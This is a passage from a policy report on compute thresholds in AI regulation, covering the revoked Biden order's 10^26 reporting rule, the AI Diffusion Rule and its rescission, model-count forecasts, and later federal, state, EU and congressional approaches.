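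- **Issue a new order.** A president could restore the reporting duty in a day, with 10^26 or any other number.
- **Propose a standing rule.** BIS would have to go through the DPA's public-comment procedure again.

These powers cover only collecting information, so a president could not use section 705 to require safety tests or to stop a company from releasing a model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

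On 15 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, BIS published another regulation with a compute threshold, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was based on export-control law, which gives the government much stronger powers than section 705, including the power to forbid unlicensed transfers.

The rule divided countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Tier 1 countries were exempt from the license requirements, Tier 2 countries could generally expect approval, and Tier 3 countries, including China, could expect refusal. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created a new category of controlled item, 4E091, for the weights of certain AI models.

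BIS again started from 10^26 training operations, but applied the threshold only to closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the threshold as "adjustable". It depended on the best open-weight model, because BIS exempted closed models less powerful than that one. BIS did not control the weights of open models, which anyone can download.

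If a company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a rival had then published the weights of a better model, the company's weights would no longer have needed a license, even though its training compute was twice the threshold. The control would have narrowed automatically as open models improved, whereas the update clause in Biden's order required an official to choose a new number.

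This mechanism suits export controls, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights when a foreign buyer can download a better model. It would suit a reporting duty less well, since the government might still want to know how a company tests and protects a model that is no longer the best. Nothing in the exemption would have lowered the threshold as algorithms improved. Someone would also have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, and compute thresholds are meant to avoid such judgments.

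BIS addressed later changes to a model more carefully here than in its reporting proposal. Under a note in the text that AGORA reproduces, foreign-produced weights remained controlled after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), so a company could not have escaped the license requirement simply by making those changes.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it had begun to rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

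The text of the AI Diffusion Rule nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government had never enforced the rule. The rescission took effect immediately, and BIS invited comments only afterwards. The rule had remained in the regulations for 673 days, 225 more than Biden's order lasted.

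Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the delay created uncertainty after May 2025 about which parts remained valid, particularly those that had written earlier BIS guidance into law. The November rule removed the 4E091 category and with it the threshold for model weights. But BIS kept both the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips.

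BIS also wrote a new compute threshold into the November rule. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips that they know a data center will use to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. At 8-bit precision, that is:

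12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1.5 million trillion = 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second

The cluster threshold in Biden's order was about 67 times higher than the new limit. A data center at the new limit, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need a little over two years to perform 10^26 operations. The administration that abandoned Biden's thresholds was evidently willing to set a lower one for a different purpose.

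A regulation gave the Biden administration's policy very little protection once the new leadership at BIS opposed it. Kessler made the AI Diffusion Rule ineffective with one instruction, much as Trump had ended the order with one signature. A final reporting rule might have attracted less hostility, because the leading AI developers had accepted mandatory reporting in principle, while chipmakers and allied governments had objected strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule.

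A Secretary who disliked the rule could also easily have neglected it, leaving it in the Code of Federal Regulations but never sending companies the questions it depended on.

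## How the number aged and what federal and state policy used afterwards

President Trump revoked the order about a month before any model publicly crossed its threshold. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists it as the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training.

xAI did the main training while the order was still in force. Musk announced in early January 2025 that pretraining, the long initial run, was complete, and the company went on refining the model afterwards. The reporting duty covered planned and current training, so xAI should already have been telling BIS about Grok-3. Whether it did remains confidential.

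### How many models are above the threshold

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10^26 at two, compared with about 30 above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so any count depends on outside estimates. Two forecasts from spring 2025 give an idea of the growth since then and in the next few years:

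| Forecast of models above 10^26 | Start of 2027 | End of 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative | about 10 | | 61 |
| Epoch AI, median | about 30 | | 235 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | about 80 | | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | | 81 (45–148) | |

Epoch AI first projects the compute used in each year's largest training run, based on how much the developer spends on hardware, how many operations per second a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario this compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which implies a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI then assumes that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%, draws their sizes from the historical distribution, and counts those above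 the threshold.

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training budget among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the training compute. They then draw models at random in each size band until the band's budget runs out.

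The forecasts are fairly close. If Epoch AI's median count grew at a steady rate from 30 to 235, it would be about 118 at the end of 2028, well inside Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI dataset of notable models. The dataset leaves out unannounced models, and Epoch AI counts a base model and its later refinements as one, while a reporting rule might count them separately. But the forecasts also include models trained in China, which BIS could not have regulated.

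### What a fixed number would have meant for reporting

BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, each spending about 333 hours a year on paperwork. Epoch AI's median forecast implies about 205 new models above 10^26 between the start of 2027 and 2030, or 68 a year. If each model took 333 hours, the total would be about 23,000 hours a year, or about eleven or twelve full-time jobs. That is probably too high, since BIS's estimate covers a whole company and one company often trains several models.

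The industry could easily afford this. BIS would have had more trouble, because its staff would have had to read the answers, ask follow-up questions and decide which of the 68 models deserved attention. Epoch AI concludes that 10^26 could become hard to use as a regulatory threshold within a few years unless regulators raise it.

### Ordinary models above the threshold and capable models below it

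A model trained with 10^26 operations was exceptional in early 2025. If the largest training runs have grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, then by early 2027 a model at the threshold will use less than a twentieth of the compute of the largest run. Such a model will also be much cheaper to train. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the price of a chip-hour stayed the same, the run that Clark priced at $69 million would cost about $15 million after three years. Newer chips usually cost more per hour, so the real saving is smaller, but many more companies can afford such a run than in 2023.

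If algorithms have kept improving at the rate cited earlier, a developer in December 2026 needs about 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 when Biden signed the order.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already gone below that figure two years earlier. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

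DeepSeek trained V3 using about a thirtieth of the order's compute threshold. It then trained V3 further to produce R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. BIS had no power to make a Chinese developer report, but an American company could have used similar methods without having to report to BIS.

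Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, can reduce the counted compute much further. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training material, and a developer trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on all of it. Training the new model takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations, about one two-thousandth of the threshold. Generating the material takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, which would not count under BIS's proposed definition of training. Even if they did count, the total would be 2% of the threshold. The small model won't match the larger one at everything, but it may come close at the tasks the developer chose.

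Compute used after training doesn't count either. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first works through the problem for 50,000 tokens, it performs about 10^16. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same. Kumar and Manning assume that 60 to 70% of AI compute goes to uses other than training released models, including answering users and running experiments.

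### Possible repairs

Raising the threshold regularly would keep the reporting load manageable, but more of the capable models that need little compute would fall below it. Lowering it would cover some of them. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold ten times lower covers only about twice as many models by the end of 2028, a median of 165 compared with 81. The true difference is probably larger, because the dataset misses many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them met its criteria for notable models.

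A relative threshold would adjust without anyone choosing a new number. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number of new models above a fixed threshold, by contrast, grows each year.

Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations. The relative threshold would be 5 × 10^25, half the order's figure. At Epoch AI's growth rate, the largest run a year later would use 2.3 × 10^27 operations, and the threshold would rise to 2.3 × 10^26. A company planning a run of 10^26 operations would have to report it in the first year but not in the second, although better algorithms would probably make the second-year model more capable.

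The main weakness of a relative threshold is that a model can drop below it when a rival trains a larger one, even if the first model's skill in biology is still dangerous. A relative threshold suits a regulator with limited staff who wants early warning of new capabilities, but not one who wants to track every model that could help someone make a weapon. It also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which the developer may want to keep secret. The government could publish an official figure each year, but that would tell competitors roughly how much compute the leading company had used.

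Lawmakers have tried adding a revenue or spending threshold to the compute threshold, which spares universities and small companies but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Testing models directly, the approach Trump chose in 2026, avoids the problems with compute thresholds, but a developer has to build a model before anyone can test it.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention training compute. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had raised concern in Washington because both were very good at finding weaknesses in software.

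Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to "develop and maintain" classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting several other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
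- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft included a request for 90 days' access. Defense One reports that the administration abandoned it two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation.

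Under the final order, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Defense One also describes the order as forbidding agencies to impose licensing, but this clause would not remove any such power an agency had under another law. The clause does not mention reporting, so it would not stop BIS from sending AI developers another survey under the Defense Production Act.

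### What was in place after 1 August

The administration said it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who told reporters that the framework "was complete", and added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would learn the details.

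Outsiders know the definition only from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They also said the framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

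The framework excludes open models, although the order does not. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can restrict access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Companies did not have a clear definition in September either. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had shown the final framework at a meeting in early August without letting anyone scan or photograph it, so attendees were relying on memory. One source summarized the definition as the government saying "you know what I mean". This vagueness may matter little while only a few large developers take part and can ask officials directly, but a new company would have no way to work out whether its model was covered.

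The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Gizmodo reported that officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

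On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal commitment to self-regulation. The signers agreed to four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. It leaves room for future laws or regulations.

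The two presidents' orders differ in almost every respect:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations by default | Classified tests of cyber capabilities |
| Compulsion | Mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary access before release |
| Publicity | Public threshold, confidential reports | Classified threshold, unpublished framework |
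| Who can change the threshold | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting four officials | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |

Testing can identify a model that is very good at hacking even if its developer used little compute, and it excludes a huge model that isn't. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, one of the main risks Biden's order addressed, would fall outside the new order unless it was also good at hacking.

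The new threshold is also easier to change, because the NSA's director can respond as soon as a new model makes the old tests too easy, without amending a regulation or inviting public comments. The Secretary of Commerce had similar freedom under Biden's order and apparently never used it, so flexibility alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will update the threshold. Everyone could see in 2024 that the number had stayed the same, but outsiders may never find out if the NSA neglects its tests.

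Voluntary access is unlikely to provoke lawsuits, whereas technology groups had threatened to challenge Biden's order, according to NOTUS. But a company can decline to take part, and the government then learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

### State and European thresholds

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the order's figure, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages, as it might have done under the BIS proposal. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

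No California agency can change the number, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. This is slower than the procedure in Biden's order, but it has a schedule, which the order's update clause lacked.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million. To address small models that learn from large ones, it covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments, including the $500 million revenue test, that brought the act closer to California's. The compute figure is part of the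 statute, so changing it appears to require another act of the legislature.

The EU's AI Act makes its threshold easier to change and to correct in individual cases. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. These provisions address both failures of a fixed threshold, which can include models that don't pose systemic risk and miss models that do. However, they require case-by-case work, which could become heavy. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, though the act won't apply to all of them.

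The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without reopening the law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The AI Act specifically lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update.

### Bills in Congress

Before Trump revoked the order, some members of Congress tried to put its numbers into a statute. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* used a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and copied the order's default figures for computing clusters. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

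Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft would require frontier developers to report to the government and undergo outside audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That could suspend much of the California and New York laws, including their thresholds. The draft adds a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer, so a small company could train a very large model without being covered.

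Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill combines thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. A spending threshold can cover a startup that has raised billions of dollars but has almost no sales, which a revenue threshold alone would miss.

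According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation after public comment. This would let the Under Secretary keep the law from covering too many ordinary models. The summary does not mention a power to lower the thresholds. Without one, Congress would have to lower them itself if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.
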